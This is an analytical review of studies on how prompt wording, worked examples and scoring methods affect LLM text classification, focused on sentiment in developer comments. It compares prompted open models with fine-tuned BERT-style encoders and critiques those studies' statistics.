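The drop in the last layers may be partly due to how the researchers trained the probes. The model chooses between "positive" and "negative" by comparing two scores, each a weighted sum of the last layer's output (after a rescaling that doesn't affect which is higher). With instruction prompts, this comparison gave the right label for 85.4% of the SST-2 reviews. A linear classifier with that accuracy therefore exists in the last layer, and a probe that performs at chance has not learned it.

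### Examples, chat tags and other remedies

The same study compares four ways of repairing a minimal prompt. The first adds two worked examples per class. The second adds chat tags, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's and that instruction-tuned models see in training. The third is calibration, with an empty text as the content-free input. The fourth adds a run of placeholder tokens to the end of the prompt. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with minimal prompts, with standard deviations in brackets.

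| Remedy | SST-2, probability | MMLU, probability | MMLU, written | AG News, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 (4.0) | 51.2 (20.7) | 39.2 (16.5) | 8.6 (14.2) |
| Worked examples | 95.1 (0.4) | 66.7 (2.4) | 63.9 (3.9) | 78.0 (2.7) |
| Chat tags | 78.3 (7.1) | 47.8 (19.9) | 68.6 (1.8) | 14.1 (18.1) |
| Calibration | 83.4 (4.4) | 52.0 (19.9) | 39.2 (16.5) | 19.9 (6.1) |
| Placeholder tokens | 83.8 (4.1) | 40.8 (14.9) | 39.2 (16.5) | 8.6 (14.2) |

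Adding examples to the prompt is the best overall fix for this model. Examples show which labels exist and what an answer looks like, which is much of what a minimal prompt leaves out. On MMLU, using an instruction instead worked about as well, giving 68.9% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points when answers were scored by probability. On AG News, examples did better than instructions, which gave 68.0% in written replies.

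Pecher and colleagues recommend combining examples with an instruction-tuned model, and their results for base models show why instruction tuning matters. On SST-2, examples raised the average accuracy of the base Llama-3.1-8B from 69.2% to 75.1%, but increased the standard deviation from 7.3 to 20.0 points. Examples also lowered the accuracy of the base Llama-3.2-3B from 82.6% to 56.6%.

It is less clear what examples add to a good instruction. With instruction prompts on SST-2 and AG News, adding examples changed almost nothing for any of the models. For the base Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on SST-2 was 77.59% without examples and 77.58% with them, and the average probability of "positive" was 0.217 both times. Four examples would normally change such numbers much more, so the models may never have received them in those runs. These results are therefore weak evidence that a clear instruction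 makes examples unnecessary.

Chat tags improved results when the label was read from the model's written reply, but worsened them when it was read from token probabilities. With tags and an instruction, the average probability of the two SST-2 labels as the first token fell from 69% to 2%, probably because the model began its reply with something other than a label. But its written replies were right 92.7% of the time, so a researcher who looked only at the first token would wrongly conclude that the tags had nearly stopped the model from answering.

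Calibration did little for this model, although the paper describes its benefits as only slightly smaller than those of examples. It helped the base Llama-3.2-3B more with SST-2 instructions, reducing the standard deviation from 11.9 to 7.0 points. Placeholder tokens often made results worse. With them, the base model scored exactly 50.92% on SST-2 under all ten instruction prompts, as it would if it gave every review the same label.

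### Does the sensitivity come from the scoring?

Large effects also appear in studies that used full instructions. Pecher and colleagues cite several, including one by Habba and colleagues (2025), and add that the changes to the prompts were often larger. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), one of the largest such studies, tested 20 models on 39 tasks. For most tasks, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the instructions and removed versions that no longer described the task, which left an average of at least 175 versions per task.

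In 21 of the 25 tasks with these automatic rewrites, the wording made a statistically significant difference to how the models ranked. In a task that asked for a word without a certain letter, changing one word of the instruction from "excludes" to "lacks" lowered average accuracy by 28 points for Flan-T5-large and raised it by 46 points for the larger Flan-T5-XL.

However, some of the lowest scores are probably due to how replies were scored. In one task, the model must pick which of two words rhymes with a third. The older OpenAI model text-davinci-002 scored 8% when a comma came before the two options and 85% when a colon did. Picking at random would score about 50%, so a score of 8% means that the model either chose the wrong word nearly every time or, more plausibly, gave replies that the scoring program didn't accept.

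Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most reported sensitivity arises this way. They gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt and scored the answers by two methods. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities of the options. In the other method, a second language model saw the question, the correct answer and the written reply, and judged whether the reply was right.

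On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% with the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the mean was 90.3% and the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but this must be a mistake, because 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3 points. One of the 12 prompts asks for an answer beginning "I have chosen option", so the model has no reason to put the option's letter first, where probability scoring checks for it.

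The explanation also holds for older models. With the judge, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points. A judge isn't always necessary. The two methods gave similarly stable results on the MATH benchmark, where the conventional program recognises equivalent ways of writing an answer.

These experiments are strong evidence that poor scoring inflates the spread in accuracy, but they do not show that the answers themselves stay the same. Three students, rather than a pattern-matching program, checked the replies to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. The answer was right under all 12 prompts or wrong under all 12 for only 73% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2-9B's overall accuracy barely changed, 14% of the sampled questions switched between right and wrong. These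 figures do not count changes from one wrong answer to another.

A judge of this kind can't label a new issue report either, because it needs the correct answer in advance. A researcher may fairly count "this looks like a defect" as correct when the true label is "bug", but a program that files issues needs one of its permitted labels. A rewording that makes the model leave out the label is therefore a problem for the project, even when the model understood the report.

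Another language model could extract the labels from the replies. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with probability scoring and pattern matching, using human readers as the standard. The extractors sometimes overlooked invalid answers, and sometimes answered the question themselves instead of reporting the model's answer. In a labelling project, some labels would then come from the extractor. Prompts that prescribed the answer format made the scoring methods agree more closely but could lower accuracy.

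Models that reason at length before answering may mention several labels in their reasoning. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports that these models' scores depend strongly on the rule used to extract the final answer. It proposes having the model generate the answer again in a simpler form, which agreed better with human evaluation than handwritten extraction rules did.

### Full definitions and structured answers

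A more recent experiment, *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026), largely avoids the problem of unreadable replies by requiring every answer in JSON, so that a program can read the label directly. It adapted its prompts from the written rules that human annotators had used in three economics studies. One task was to decide whether a chat message contained a promise, and the other two were to rate how many steps of strategic reasoning a message showed.

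Their shortest prompts described the categories in a single line, making them similar to Pecher and colleagues' instruction prompts. The longest contained 1,000 to 1,500 words of definitions, borderline cases and background. At both lengths, the researchers varied the layout, such as by replacing bullet lists with plain paragraphs. They also varied the framing, which consisted of an opening sentence about the task and a role such as "behavioral economist". The table shows how many changes significantly raised or lowered accuracy.

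| Model | Layout, short prompt | Layout, full rules | Framing, short prompt | Framing, full rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Scoring errors and missing label lists can't explain all of the sensitivity. With the short prompt, half of the layout changes mattered for Qwen3.5-9B, even though the prompt stated the task and the labels, and the answers were easy to read. With the full rules, none of the 12 changes had a significant effect. The framing results are less clear because the opening sentence also identified the kind of experiment the messages came from, which a short prompt otherwise left out.

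Full rules were most useful where the categories were unfamiliar. On one strategic-reasoning task, they raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B from 50.1% to 83.0% and that of Qwen3.5-9B from 53.1% to 70.8%. On the promise task, where the category is familiar, they helped neither model. "Bug" is also a familiar word, but a project's own rule for what counts as a bug may not be familiar, so the prompt has to supply that rule but not the word's ordinary meaning.

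Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that a well-specified prompt gives consistent labels regardless of its formatting or phrasing, but their test only compares the prompts' overall accuracy. It counts the messages that only one of two prompts labels correctly and checks whether one prompt is right on significantly more of them. A new layout that corrected 40 labels and made 40 others wrong would show no effect. They also kept only messages on which two human annotators had agreed, which excludes many of the borderline cases where a model's label is most likely to change.

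## Sentiment in developer comments: three prompts and one to five examples

Developers often write sentences whose sentiment careful readers disagree about. The people who labelled one dataset marked "Less likely to be blocked by paranoid firewall configurations" as negative, but two researchers who later reread it thought it was positive. Zhang and colleagues measured how open models' scores on this kind of text changed with the prompt, and then with one, three or five worked examples.

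The study tested the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat, Vicuna and WizardLM, chosen from a public leaderboard in August 2023. Vicuna and WizardLM are further-trained versions of Llama 2, so the study covers one family of models, and a fairly old one. Its scores are weak evidence of what open models can do now, but its problems with small samples, percentages and answers that weren't permitted can affect tests of any model.

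### Five datasets, labelled by different rules

| Dataset | Texts | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerrit | 1,600 code review comments | 398 | 1,202 (neutral or positive) | – | 114 |
| GitHub | 7,122 comments on pull requests and commits | 2,087 | 3,022 | 2,013 | 250 |
| Google Play | 341 app reviews | 130 | 25 | 186 | 35 |
| Jira | 926 sentences from issue comments | 636 | – | 290 | 76 |
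| Stack Overflow | 1,500 sentences about Java libraries and APIs | 178 | 1,191 | 131 | 109 |

Different teams made these datasets. For Gerrit, three people labelled each comment, and the final version has only two classes, negative and non-negative. For GitHub, people labelled 4,000 comments by hand, then used an existing sentiment tool to generate proposed labels for the rest, which they confirmed. The Jira sentences originally had emotion labels. Another team later relabelled love and joy as "positive" and anger and sadness as "negative", which left no neutral class.

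To save computing time, Zhang and colleagues ran the models on a sample of each test set except Google Play's, which has only 35 reviews. Each of those reviews counts for 2.9 points of accuracy. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of test items is about 2.5 points on GitHub and 6.8 points on Google Play. Macro-F1, the study's main measure, can vary even more, because the neutral class makes up a third of the score but probably includes only two or three of the 35 Google Play reviews.

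### Three prompts

All three prompts name the source of the text and list the permitted labels, so none is underspecified. The researchers describe the differences between the prompts as subtle changes in structure and tone.

| | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Please perform Sentiment Classification task" | "Please categorize the sentiment expressed" | "I will give you a sentence" |
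| Label list | In brackets: negative, neutral, positive | Numbered: positive, neutral, negative | Numbered: positive, neutral, negative |
| Tells the model to return only the label | Yes | No | No |

Prompt 1 differs from Prompt 0 in its wording, the order of the labels, their numbering and the instruction about the answer, so any of these four differences could explain a change in score. Prompts 1 and 2 differ only in wording, so comparing them is a better test of rewording.

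The table gives the macro-F1 for Prompts 0, 1 and 2, in that order, with the spread in brackets.

| Model | Gerrit | GitHub | Google Play | Jira | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | 0.73, 0.71, 0.75 (0.04) | 0.68, 0.64, 0.68 (0.04) | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 (0) | 0.83, 0.71, 0.78 (0.12) | 0.45, 0.50, 0.51 (0.06) |
| Vicuna | 0.73, 0.73, 0.70 (0.03) | 0.72, 0.65, 0.67 (0.07) | 0.98, 0.74, 0.82 (0.24) | 0.85, 0.69, 0.75 (0.16) | 0.59, 0.56, 0.53 (0.06) |
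| WizardLM | 0.69, 0.69, 0.68 (0.01) | 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 (0.01) | 0.80, 0.82, 0.79 (0.03) | 0.81, 0.82, 0.77 (0.05) | 0.41, 0.59, 0.52 (0.18) |

The median spread is 0.05. The largest is Vicuna's 0.24 on Google Play, measured on only 35 reviews. The accuracy figures imply that Vicuna labelled 34 of them correctly with Prompt 0, 28 with Prompt 1 and 31 with Prompt 2. Llama 2-Chat's macro-F1 on Google Play was 0.89 with every prompt, a spread of zero, but at least one label changed, since its accuracy was 91% with Prompts 0 and 1 and 94% with Prompt 2.

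Prompts 1 and 2 differ by 0.036 on average and never by more than 0.08, while Prompts 0 and 1 differ by 0.063 on average. One would expect this if the label list or the "label only" instruction matters in addition to the wording, but 15 comparisons on small samples are too few to be sure.

No prompt was best for all three models. Prompt 0 gave Vicuna its best score on every dataset, tied with Prompt 1 on Gerrit. WizardLM did best with Prompt 1 on three of the five datasets. Zhang and colleagues advise trying several prompts on a sample and keeping the best one. This is sensible if the sample is large enough, but with 35 reviews a developer could easily choose a prompt that scored best by chance.

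### The 43.9% figure

The paper's most striking number is a 43.9% difference between two prompts for WizardLM on Stack Overflow, where macro-F1 was 0.41 with Prompt 0 and 0.59 with Prompt 1. The percentage is the 0.18 difference divided by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score would give 30.5%.

Accuracy rises from 65% to 73% in the same comparison, or about nine more correct sentences out of 109. Macro-F1 magnifies the change because the sample has only about 13 negative and 10 positive sentences.

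All the models did rather badly on this dataset. Only one of the nine combinations of model and prompt (Vicuna with Prompt 1, at 82%) beat the 79% from always answering "neutral". With Prompt 0, Llama 2-Chat got at least 42 sentences wrong, although no more than about 23 in the sample are positive or negative. It must therefore have labeled as positive or negative at least 19 sentences that the annotators considered neutral.

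### What the significance tests can show

Zhang and colleagues compared the prompts in pairs using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences between two prompts, one for each model and dataset, by size and checks whether the ranks favour one prompt. Because there were three comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.0167 (0.05 divided by 3).

| Comparison | p-value | Significant? |
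|---|---|---|
| Prompt 0 and Prompt 1 | 0.0520 | No |
| Prompt 0 and Prompt 2 | 0.0048 | Yes |
| Prompt 1 and Prompt 2 | 1.0 | No |

The test checks whether one prompt is generally better than another, not whether the choice of prompt matters. If one prompt were 20 points better on half of the datasets and 20 points worse on the other half, the test would find no difference, although the choice would matter a great deal on each dataset. The p-value of 1.0 for Prompts 1 and 2 is therefore compatible with the table, where their scores differ in 13 of 15 cases.

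Even the one significant result is doubtful, because the same test gives no significant results on the rounded macro-F1 scores alone (p-values of about 0.21, 0.16 and 0.55). The researchers' hypotheses also covered micro-F1 and AUC, which measures how well a model's probabilities rank the texts of one class above the others. Prompt 0 had the highest AUC in 12 of 15 cases, which may be why it came out ahead.

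The AUC scores are hard to interpret because the researchers asked the model, in a further message, to state a probability for each label, rather than taking the probabilities from the model's own calculations. With five examples, Llama 2-Chat labelled all 35 Google Play reviews correctly, but its AUC was only 0.76. For one review that it correctly labelled negative, it gave a probability of 0.2 for "negative" and 0.8 for "positive".

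### An error in the percentages

The paper also gives the spreads in micro-F1 as percentages of the lowest score. In the September 2024 version, the percentages for Vicuna are wrong. All five equal the spread divided by 0.48, but none of Vicuna's micro-F1 scores is 0.48. The averages over the three models are therefore too high.

| | Gerrit | GitHub | Google Play | Jira | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
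| Vicuna's lowest micro-F1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Vicuna's spread | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Vicuna, as printed | 2.1% | 12.5% | 35.4% | 31.3% | 8.3% |
| Vicuna, recomputed | 1.2% | 9.1% | 21.3% | 21.1% | 5.1% |
| Average of three models, as printed | 1.5% | 6.7% | 14.0% | 18.7% | 12.9% |
| Average of three models, recomputed | 1.2% | 5.6% | 9.3% | 15.3% | 11.8% |

The averages should therefore range from 1.2% to 15.3%, not 1.5% to 18.7%. The macro-F1 percentages, including the 43.9%, are calculated correctly. Jira still has the largest average spread in micro-F1 after the correction, but much of that spread has little to do with judging sentiment.

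### Why the prompt mattered so much on Jira

The Jira prompts offered only two labels, "positive" and "negative", but the models sometimes answered "neutral". Because Zhang and colleagues counted these answers as errors, the Jira scores are a lower bound on performance.

With Prompt 1, Vicuna answered "neutral", which was not a permitted label, for 19 of the 76 sentences. Its accuracy was 71%, or 22 errors, so it confused positive with negative only three times. It was right on 54 (95%) of the 57 sentences for which it chose a permitted label, though this probably overstates its ability because the other 19 may well be the hardest. If Vicuna had guessed randomly between positive and negative for those 19, its overall accuracy would have been about 84%, close to the 86% it reached with Prompt 0. Most of the gap between the two prompts could therefore come from how often Vicuna kept to the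 permitted labels.

"Neutral" is often a reasonable label for these sentences. In one, a developer says there is no need to reference a variable because it's an object, and the dataset labels this negative. Most projects would be better off allowing "neutral", but a project that wants only two labels has to enforce them, for example by comparing the probabilities of just those two.

The paper reports that worked examples reduced the problem. Vicuna answered "neutral" 11 times with one example, 8 with three and 5 with five. However, the prompts with examples were built on Prompt 0, while the count of 19 is for Prompt 1. The error counts in the table are calculated from the reported accuracies.

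| Vicuna on Jira | Errors among 76 sentences | "Neutral" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, no examples | 22 | 19 |
| Prompt 0, no examples | 11 | 11 at most |
| Prompt 0, one example | 17 | 11 |
| Prompt 0, three examples | 10 | 8 |
| Prompt 0, five examples | 8 | 5 |

With Prompt 0 and no examples, Vicuna made 11 errors in total, so it can't have answered "neutral" more than 11 times. The change of prompt is therefore enough to explain the fall from 19 to 11, and the single example may have had no effect. The further fall from 11 to 5 is better evidence that examples help, because the prompt wording stayed the same.

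### One, three or five examples

Over all five datasets, examples made less difference than they did on Jira. These are the averages of the macro-F1 scores with Prompt 0:

| Examples | Llama 2-Chat | Vicuna | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| One | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Three | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Five | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A single example lowered the average score for two of the three models. Compared with no examples, five examples raised the score in nine of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in two. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between five examples and none (p = 0.674). Here too, the test would not detect gains and losses that cancel out.

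On Google Play, five examples in the prompt raised Llama 2-Chat's macro-F1 from 0.89 to 1.00 but lowered Vicuna's from 0.98 to 0.77, although both models were given the same examples. The clearest loss is on GitHub, which has the largest test sample. One example reduced Llama 2-Chat's accuracy from 68% to 54%, a difference of about 35 of the 250 comments, and five examples brought it back only to 60%.

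On Gerrit, the scores of all three models fell by 0.01 to 0.03 as the number of examples rose from one to five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer prompts may confuse the models, since Gerrit has the longest texts. But Gerrit's comments average only 29 tokens, so five of them add about 150 tokens to the prompt. With only 114 comments, declines this small could also easily be chance.

It is hard to say more about the number of examples because the researchers drew only one set of each size for each dataset. Going from one example to three therefore also changed which texts and labels the model saw. A single example can show only one label, which the model may then repeat too often. The one example for Google Play was an angry review of a banking app, labelled negative, and a happy review might have led to quite different scores. To separate the effect of the number of examples from that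 of their choice, researchers would have to draw several sets of each size and average the results.

### The sentences that every model got wrong

With Prompt 0 and no examples, all three models mislabelled the same 82 of the 584 test items. With five examples, they mislabelled the same 69. Both groups included 46 of the same items, and two of the researchers read these to work out why the models had mislabelled them.

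The largest group, with 16 items, is polar facts, which are statements of fact that most people would welcome or regret. For example, a developer may report that a build has failed, which is bad news, without expressing any feeling. Such sentences are labeled neutral in the GitHub and Stack Overflow datasets but negative in Gerrit and Jira. The prompts differed between datasets only in the name of the source and the shorter label list for Jira, so they included no indication of which rule applied.

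In another 13 cases, the researchers disagreed with the original label, as they did with the sentence about firewalls. Five more involved polite phrases, such as "Good luck!", which the Stack Overflow dataset labels as neutral. Four were labelled positive or negative but showed no visible feeling, such as a remark that a fault caused "just unnecessary retransmits". Only the remaining eight were plain mistakes, where the model missed something obvious to a human reader, such as a sad emoticon at the end of a GitHub comment.

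So for 38 of the 46 items, the errors come at least partly from the labels or an unstated rule. These are the hardest items in the test, so the share is probably lower among the models' other errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding each dataset's labelling rules to the prompt, but did not test this. For GitHub comments, an easy first rule to add would be "Label a report of a problem as neutral unless the writer expresses a feeling about it."

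In *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*, Alfayez and Binkhonain (2026) tested several zero-shot methods on seven datasets, including the same Gerrit, GitHub, Google Play and Jira data. One method turns the text and each label name into vectors and picks the label whose vector is most similar to the text's. It uses no written instruction, so only the label wording can be changed. The best results came from expert-chosen label wordings, used with either this method or GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only text-generating model in the study. Disputable annotations and polar facts were again the main causes of error.

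### Newer open models

*Explorando o Potencial e a Viabilidade de LLMs Open-Source* (2024), a study in Portuguese by Neves, Sousa and colleagues, tested the next generation of open models with six prompts. It used PRemo, a set of 1,791 messages from pull-request discussions in 36 projects, which 19 specialists had labelled by hand. The sample is larger than in the 2023 tests, so differences of a few points are more meaningful. The scores are F1, but the paper doesn't specify how they were averaged over the three classes.

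| Prompt contains | Gemma 1.1 7B | Mistral 0.2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Labels and a rule, briefly worded | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Labels and the same rule, in more words | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Labels and one example | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Labels and three examples | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Labels, the rule and one example with reasoning | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

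The rule labels love and joy as positive, anger, sadness and fear as negative, surprise according to context, and messages without emotion as neutral. The brief and long versions have nearly the same meaning and list the labels in the same order, so comparing them tests little besides the wording. The difference is 0.01 for Mistral, 0.04 for Gemma and 0.10 for Llama. Llama's difference is larger than any between Prompts 1 and 2 in the tests of 2023 models, even though the prompt now defines its labels.

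Adding the brief version of the rule raised Mistral's score by 0.11 but lowered Llama's by 0.10, compared with the prompt that only listed the labels. Llama's score also fell by 0.09 with one example and by 0.11 with three. The examples were invented and rather extreme, such as "This code looks great! Good job." for positive and a demand to redo terrible code from scratch for negative. Real pull-request messages are rarely that clear, and examples closer to the borderline might have helped more.

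There is less evidence on specific emotions. The review *Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling* (2026) describes a study by Imran and colleagues in which BERT-based classifiers detected emotions in developers' messages better than zero-shot language models did.

A larger study, *Leveraging large language models for sentiment analysis in GitHub pull request discussions* (2026), tested ten open and commercial models on 8,913 messages, with and without examples. The total matches the 1,791 PRemo messages plus the 7,122 comments in the GitHub dataset that Zhang and colleagues used. GPT-4o did best overall, but two smaller open models, Mistral Small and the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, came close. Technical terms, emotionally charged keywords and missing context still caused errors. Fine-tuned encoders did very well on one dataset and noticeably worse on the other,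 PRemo.

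## Sentiment in developer comments: prompted models against fine-tuned encoders

On four of the five sentiment datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, the best fine-tuned encoder had a higher macro-F1 than the best prompted model. The exception was Google Play, where the prompted model scored 1.00 and the encoder 0.57. They concluded that projects should prompt an open model when labels are few and unbalanced, and fine-tune an encoder when labels are plentiful and balanced. The advice on fine-tuning holds up well in other studies, but the advice on prompting rests mainly on Google Play, where three neutral reviews account for most of the gap in scores.

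### Five encoders on five datasets

The encoders were BERT and four related models. RoBERTa was trained on more text than BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT are lighter versions of it, and XLNet was trained to predict the words of a sentence in shuffled order. All five encoders used batches of 32 texts, a limit of 256 tokens per text, and a learning rate (which controls the size of each weight update) of 0.00002. The five passes through the data amount to about 900 updates on GitHub but only 45 on Google Play, so the Google Play encoders might have improved with longer training.

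| Dataset | Training labels | Best macro-F1, prompted | Best macro-F1, encoder | Most correct, prompted | Most correct, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | about 5,700 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 180 of 250 | 235 of 250 |
| Gerrit | 1,280 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 96 of 114 | 98 of 114 |
| Stack Overflow | 1,200 | 0.65 | 0.68 | about 90 of 109 | 97 of 109 |
| Jira | about 740 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 70 of 76 | 74 of 76 |
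| Google Play | about 270 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 35 of 35 | 29 of 35 |

The last two columns follow from the best micro-F1 scores, which sometimes belong to a different model from the best macro-F1.

The gap on GitHub is far too large to be chance. Even if RoBERTa and the best prompted model had no errors in common, RoBERTa alone would be right on 70 comments and the prompted model alone on 15. A coin tossed 85 times would split that unevenly less than once in ten million tries. The differences of two comments on Gerrit and four sentences on Jira could easily be chance.

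Two other studies found a similar gap on GitHub. Saifullah, Azmain and Hye (2025), in *Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering*, compared the commercial model GPT-4o-mini with published encoder scores on the same data split. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 0.72, against 0.92 for BERT. On the full test set of 713 comments, Alfayez and Binkhonain's best zero-shot method scored 0.79 and their best encoders scored 0.94.

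Part of this advantage comes from learning the annotators' rules. During fine-tuning, an encoder is trained on thousands of examples of how they treated borderline comments, while the prompts did not cover such cases. Alfayez and Binkhonain's tests of label wording suggest how much this matters. With the plain labels "positive", "negative" and "neutral", GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.73 on all 7,122 GitHub comments. When the labels named emotions, such as joy or love for positive, it scored 0.83, closing about half the gap to the encoders. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) makes the comparison more equal by giving its prompted models the annotators' definitions and instructions.

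The way the GitHub dataset was labelled may also favour encoders. A trained sentiment tool proposed almost half of the labels, and such labels may be easy for another trained classifier to reproduce. That would fit the encoders' weaker results on the hand-labelled PRemo messages, though PRemo's much smaller size could also explain them.

### Three neutral reviews on Google Play

The Google Play test set has about 13 negative, 3 neutral and 19 positive reviews. With five examples in the prompt, Llama 2-Chat labelled all 35 correctly. DistilBERT, the best encoder, got 29 right. Zhang and colleagues report a 75.4% improvement in macro-F1, but Llama 2-Chat labelled only 21% more reviews correctly than DistilBERT.

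Macro-F1 is very sensitive to the neutral class here. Suppose a classifier makes one mistake, calling a neutral review negative:

$$F1_{\text{neutral}}=\frac{2\times2}{2\times2+0+1}=0.80,\qquad F1_{\text{negative}}=\frac{2\times13}{2\times13+1+0}=0.96,\qquad F1_{\text{positive}}=1$$

One wrong label out of 35 lowers the average by 0.08, to 0.92. If the error were instead a positive review labeled negative, the average would be 0.98, which is Vicuna's score with Prompt 0.

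A classifier that never predicts "neutral" has an F1 of zero for that class, so its macro-F1 cannot exceed two thirds (0.67). The score must be lower still, because the classifier mislabels the three neutral reviews. If it labels all three positive and makes no other mistakes, its F1 for positive is 0.93 and its macro-F1 is 0.64.

DistilBERT's 0.57 is not far below that ceiling. It must have mislabelled every neutral review, because if even one of its 29 correct labels had been for a neutral review, its score would be at least 0.66. The neutral class accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43 gap between the two methods. The training data contained about 20 neutral reviews, which is very few to learn a class from.

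Zhang and colleagues also tried leaving the encoders unchanged and training simple classifiers on their vectors. On Google Play, a naive Bayes classifier trained on BERT's vectors reached a macro-F1 of 0.58 but labelled only 24 reviews correctly. It beat DistilBERT on the study's main measure, although it got five fewer reviews right. Across all five datasets, fine-tuning was clearly better, averaging a macro-F1 of 0.75 against 0.57 for the best type of simple classifier.

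On these 35 reviews, the prompted models had higher macro-F1 than the encoders with all six prompts. The three prompted models scored between 0.74 and 1.00, while the five encoders scored between 0.39 and 0.57. In 15 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, the prompted model also labeled more reviews correctly than DistilBERT.

However, the lead nearly disappeared when Alfayez and Binkhonain tested other models on a Google Play test set of the same size. GPT-3.5 Turbo made four errors and DistilBERT six, with macro-F1 scores of 0.61 and 0.58. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores imply that it, too, missed every neutral review. The size of a prompted model's lead therefore depends heavily on whether it labels those three reviews correctly.

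The test could have been larger, because researchers can run a zero-shot prompt on all 341 reviews, including the 25 neutral ones. Alfayez and Binkhonain did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose best macro-F1 was 0.67, with 89% accuracy. We can't infer from its score how Llama 2-Chat, a different model, would have done, but a perfect score on 35 reviews is weak evidence that a classifier makes no errors.

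### The best of 18 against the best of five

Each prompted score in the comparison is the highest of 18, from three models with six prompts each. Zhang and colleagues picked it using the test data, so it overstates how well the prompted models would do on new data. The encoder score has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it is the highest of five.

If all 18 prompted classifiers and all five encoders had the same true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the best prompted result on 35 reviews would average about 91% and the best encoder result about 88%. Real classifiers often fail on the same texts, so their best results probably exceed their true accuracy by less than this.

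Averaging the scores removes this advantage. These are the mean macro-F1 scores over all 18 prompted combinations and all five encoders:

| | GitHub | Gerrit | Stack Overflow | Jira | Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Encoders | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

The same method still leads on each dataset, but the encoders' lead grows from 0.06 to 0.14 on Jira and from 0.03 to 0.09 on Stack Overflow. A developer who picks a prompt without testing it can expect a score closer to these averages than to the best scores. A developer with labelled data can choose both the prompt and the encoder on a validation set, then use the test set once.

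The encoder scores are also uncertain because Zhang and colleagues appear to have trained each encoder only once per dataset; they mention no repeated runs. Fine-tuning results vary by chance, since the new classification layer starts with random weights and the training texts arrive in random order. With the same training settings, XLNet got 20 of the 35 Google Play reviews right in Zhang and colleagues' study and 27 in Alfayez and Binkhonain's. The two teams may also have split the data differently, but both splits were equally arbitrary. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) handles this better by reporting the mean and standard deviation over three training runs for each encoder and three runs for each prompted model.

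### What p = 0.277 can show

Zhang and colleagues also compared Llama 2-Chat with RoBERTa, which they considered the best prompted model and the best fine-tuned encoder respectively, and found no significant difference overall (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p = 0.277).

With one pair of scores per dataset, this test could never have found a significant difference. The most extreme outcome is that the same model wins on all five datasets. If either model were equally likely to win each time, that would happen with probability

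$$2\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5=0.0625$$

This is already above the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the differences are.

The macro-F1 scores alone give p = 0.81. Getting 0.277 requires pooling the macro-F1, micro-F1 and AUC scores, which makes 15 pairs. These three measures tend to rise and fall together because they score the same model on the same texts. All three favour Llama 2-Chat on Google Play, and all three favour RoBERTa on GitHub, Jira and Stack Overflow. The test treats the 15 pairs as independent, although they come from only five datasets.

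The p-value therefore shows only that neither model won consistently enough across this small collection, and is not evidence that the two methods perform equally well. It also doesn't test the researchers' rule, because under that rule each method wins on some datasets, and opposite wins partly cancel in this test. Finding out which method is better for a particular kind of text requires comparing their answers text by text within a dataset, as in the coin-toss calculation for GitHub.

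### Few labels or unbalanced labels?

Google Play meets both of the rule's conditions, since it has the fewest labels and only 7% of its reviews are neutral. GitHub has the most labels and the most balanced classes. Comparing these two datasets therefore can't show whether the number of labels or their balance matters more.

Stack Overflow is almost as unbalanced as Google Play, with 9% of sentences in its rarest class, but fine-tuned encoders did slightly better than prompted models there. Stack Overflow has about 105 training sentences in that class, while Google Play has 20. A shortage of examples in the rarest class would explain the results on both datasets, though five datasets are too few to establish this.

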